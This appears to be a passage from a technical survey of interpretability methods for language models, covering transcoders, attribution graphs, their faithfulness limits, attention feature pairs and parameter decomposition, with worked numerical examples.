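where ŷ is the transcoder's output. Leaving attention and normalisation aside for a moment, the direct effect of a feature s on a feature t in a later layer is now z_s · (d_s · e_t), where d_s is the decoder vector of s and e_t the encoder vector of t. The strength z_s depends on the input, but the number in brackets is the same for every input. In language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and readable as SAEs.

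### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a_k lists the strengths of the features at layer k, the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k.

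They trained one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. On average, 88 features are active per token, and the reconstruction error is about 11.5%. They trained another with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. About 235 features are active per token, and the error is 21.7%.

To explain the model's output for one prompt, they build an attribution graph:

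1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the factors by which normalisation divides, and the output of every MLP layer.
2. Compute the active features and their reconstruction of each MLP output.
3. At every layer and token, add the difference between the true output and the reconstruction as a constant error term.
4. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values.
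5. Compute the direct effect of each feature, input token and error term on every later feature and on the output. These effects are the edges of the graph.
6. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. With the usual settings, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

Steps 2 to 4 produce what Ameisen and colleagues call the local replacement model. Its activations and outputs match the original model's exactly on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match by correcting any errors in the transcoder's output, so it would be exact even if the transcoder's features were all zero.

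The frozen quantities are what make the edges linear. A feature adds its decoder vectors to the residual stream in proportion to its strength. On the way to a later feature, attention heads multiply this contribution by fixed weights and matrices, and normalisation divides it by a fixed number. The later feature then takes the dot product of the result with its encoder vector. Every one of these operations is linear, so the edge from s to t is

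A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where w(s→t) is a constant for this prompt. The edges into t add up exactly to its pre-activation, the value that t has before it applies its threshold. The threshold, which sets weak features to zero, is the only nonlinear step left. An effect that passes through a chain of features is therefore not strictly linear, because a feature in the middle may switch off.

The parts of a linear model can add up exactly even when the model mispredicts the effect of removing one of them. Suppose that normalisation divides a vector by its length, that feature s adds (3, 0) to the residual stream, and that the rest of the model adds (0, 4). The vector is then (3, 4), with a length of 5. If feature t has the encoder vector (1, 1), its pre-activation is 3/5 + 4/5 = 1.4, of which s contributes 0.6. With the length frozen at 5, removing s lowers the pre-activation to 0.8. In the original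 model, the length would also shrink from 5 to 4, so the pre-activation would fall only to 1. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation. Like Golden's linear maps, that model is exact only at the input used to build it.

Cross-layer features also make graphs shorter. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. With separate transcoders, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a chain of seven steps consisting only of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but can misrepresent the model. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph hides this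 process even if the original model uses it.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

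Lindsey and colleagues labelled the active features and grouped those with similar roles by hand. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate features that promote "Austin", and both raise the score of "Austin" directly. The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, so memorisation may play a part too. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut.

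After fixing the labels and groups, they tested the graph by intervening in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not lead to Sacramento.

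However, removing features was often not enough to change the output, and Ameisen and colleagues had to set them to a negative multiple of their original value. For some replacements that weren't US states, they had to inject features at a higher strength. They suspect that the features capture the mechanism incompletely, so removing them leaves part of it working.

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 only partly predicted what happened when features were suppressed. The graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Both changes affected only the last digit, as expected if the pathways are separate,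 but the graph was less accurate about the arithmetic within them.

### How closely the replacement matches the model

To measure what the features explain by themselves, Ameisen and colleagues dropped the error terms and let attention and normalisation run normally. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To exclude trivial cases, they used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Errors also compound in this test, because each layer of the replacement receives inputs distorted by earlier errors.

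Another measure is the replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. On one prompt, the score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with separate ones. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which still leaves about a fifth of the influence coming from error terms that nobody can interpret.

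Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with interventions on the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much every later feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. The influence scores ignore the direction of an effect, so the correlation doesn't test whether the graph has the correct sign. The experiments also hold attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, which makes direct effects between features almost certain to match the graph's predictions. The comparison is therefore mainly a test of indirect effects, in which one feature activates a second and the second activates a third.

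A broader test perturbs the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compares how their activations change. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). The discrepancies grew significantly over the following layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but replacement models that used them matched the original slightly less well in direction and clearly less well in size, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a closer match to the model's mechanism.

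Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The examples they published are successes, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

### What a graph leaves out

Many of the failures come from the frozen attention patterns. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, even though choosing where to attend is most of the task. The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions, where the graph shows the letter B being copied from the correct option but not how the model selected that option.

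Error terms have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which made it impossible to tell what triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little such text in training.

The graphs also show only active features, but a feature's inactivity can matter just as much. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are on by default until features for well-known people suppress them. To understand why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers need to know why these features are off. They can add inactive features to a graph, but they first have to guess which of millions are relevant. Ameisen and colleagues chose which ones to add by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented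 "Michael Batkin".

Each graph describes a single prompt. The direct weights between features, w = d_s · e_t, stay the same for all prompts, so they could in principle describe the replacement model in general. But many of the largest weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. The features themselves may also be too narrow to reveal a general rule. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew.

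### Simplified models on new data

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder with no error on its training text might still have learned a different function from the original model, so it could fail to match the model on other text. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows that this kind of failure occurs with other common simplifications.

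Researchers trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. Each model had to predict the next closing bracket, which requires finding the last bracket still open. The researchers then simplified the queries and keys of the second attention layer, either by keeping only the directions in which these vectors varied most or by replacing each vector with the centre of a cluster of similar ones.

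The simplified model, with only four dimensions left, made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have concluded that the original generalises worse than it does.

The simplified queries and keys kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the model needed for unfamiliar patterns. A simplification can lose such distinctions even if it captures most of the variation. If one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, keeping only the first retains 99% of the total, but the model may need the second to get rare cases right.

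A simplified model can also overestimate how well the original generalises, even when the simplification doesn't depend on any data. In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues made the attention layer attend only to its highest-scoring token. The simplified model closely matched the original on new patterns of familiar depth, but did slightly better than the original on more deeply nested brackets.

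They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, probably an induction head, reduced agreement on these predictions to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. But deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap.

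Friedman and colleagues studied small models, simplified one component at a time, and didn't test transcoders, so their results don't provide an error rate for attribution graphs. But a replacement model that swaps out every MLP layer at once can introduce errors in more places, and the scrambled malware request suggests that unusual inputs are a problem for it too.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

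Anthropic's researchers addressed the missing attention patterns four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from a head's attention score for two tokens, before the softmax. If x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two tokens and W combines the head's query and key matrices, the score is x_qᵀ W x_k. Writing each stream as a sum of SAE features, with strengths aᵢ and bⱼ and decoder vectors uᵢ and vⱼ, gives

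score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

Each term depends on a pair of features. Halving either feature halves the term, and halving both reduces it to a quarter, so scores for single features can't replace the pairs. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for one head, though a few may dominate.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, important heads had high scores because features on "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle matched features on the second "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features in the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads, which they attribute to other heads compensating.

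The method also revealed a mechanism that the earlier graphs couldn't show. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't, whereas they had expected the model to recall the colour first and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

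The sum explains a head's scores but not its attention weights, which also depend on the scores of competing tokens. A token with a score of 2 gets 88% of the attention if the only other token has a score of 0, but 12% if the other token has a score of 4. The researchers can inspect the competing tokens' scores, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Error terms also remain a problem. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to features marking the correct answer, but they couldn't fully trace how the model had computed those features.

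The new graphs explain more of the attention, but they also lose the exact linear sums that transcoders made possible. To work out which head carried each effect, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, because otherwise the number of possible routes through the heads would grow exponentially with the number of layers between two features. But SAEs leave the original MLP layers in place, so effects through those layers are once again gradient estimates, which the researchers warn may hold only very close to the given prompt.

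Other researchers look for simpler descriptions of the same scores. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify small sets of directions through which tokens cause a head to attend to them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, some of which represent categories of meaning.

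### Sparse features in image models

Transcoders also offer an alternative to heatmaps for vision transformers, because a feature can represent a visual concept as well as a place. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests them in ViT-B/32, a standard model with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, where separate transcoders for each layer performed about as well as cross-layer ones. The model stayed almost as accurate when transcoders replaced only the late MLP layers, but accuracy fell when they replaced the MLPs in all layers and for all tokens. The paper attributes this drop to the difficulty of reproducing what early layers compute from the patches. A graph of the late layers may therefore be fairly reliable, but it would start from features that already combine information from many patches.

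*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. It replaces 32 MLP layers with transcoders at once, without error terms, and compares the final images with the original model's on 512 prompts. This is a stricter test than matching the activations at each layer, because small errors can build up over the model's four generation steps.

### Decomposing the weights

SAEs and transcoders divide up a network's activations, which depend on the data that researchers feed into it. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. It looks for simpler sets of weights that add up to the original ones,

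W = W₁ + W₂ + …,

and of which any one input needs only a few. If the sum is exact, all the parts together are the original network, so there is no separately trained stand-in that might have learned a different mechanism.

The outputs of the parts still don't add up to the output of the whole. Suppose a ReLU unit has a weight of 1, which the decomposition splits into 3 and −2. For an input of 1, the whole unit outputs 1, but the parts used separately output 3 and 0. Researchers therefore need a way to decide which parts matter for a given input, and one version of the decomposition method uses attribution. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed this version among the approaches that had shown initial success in small-scale settings.
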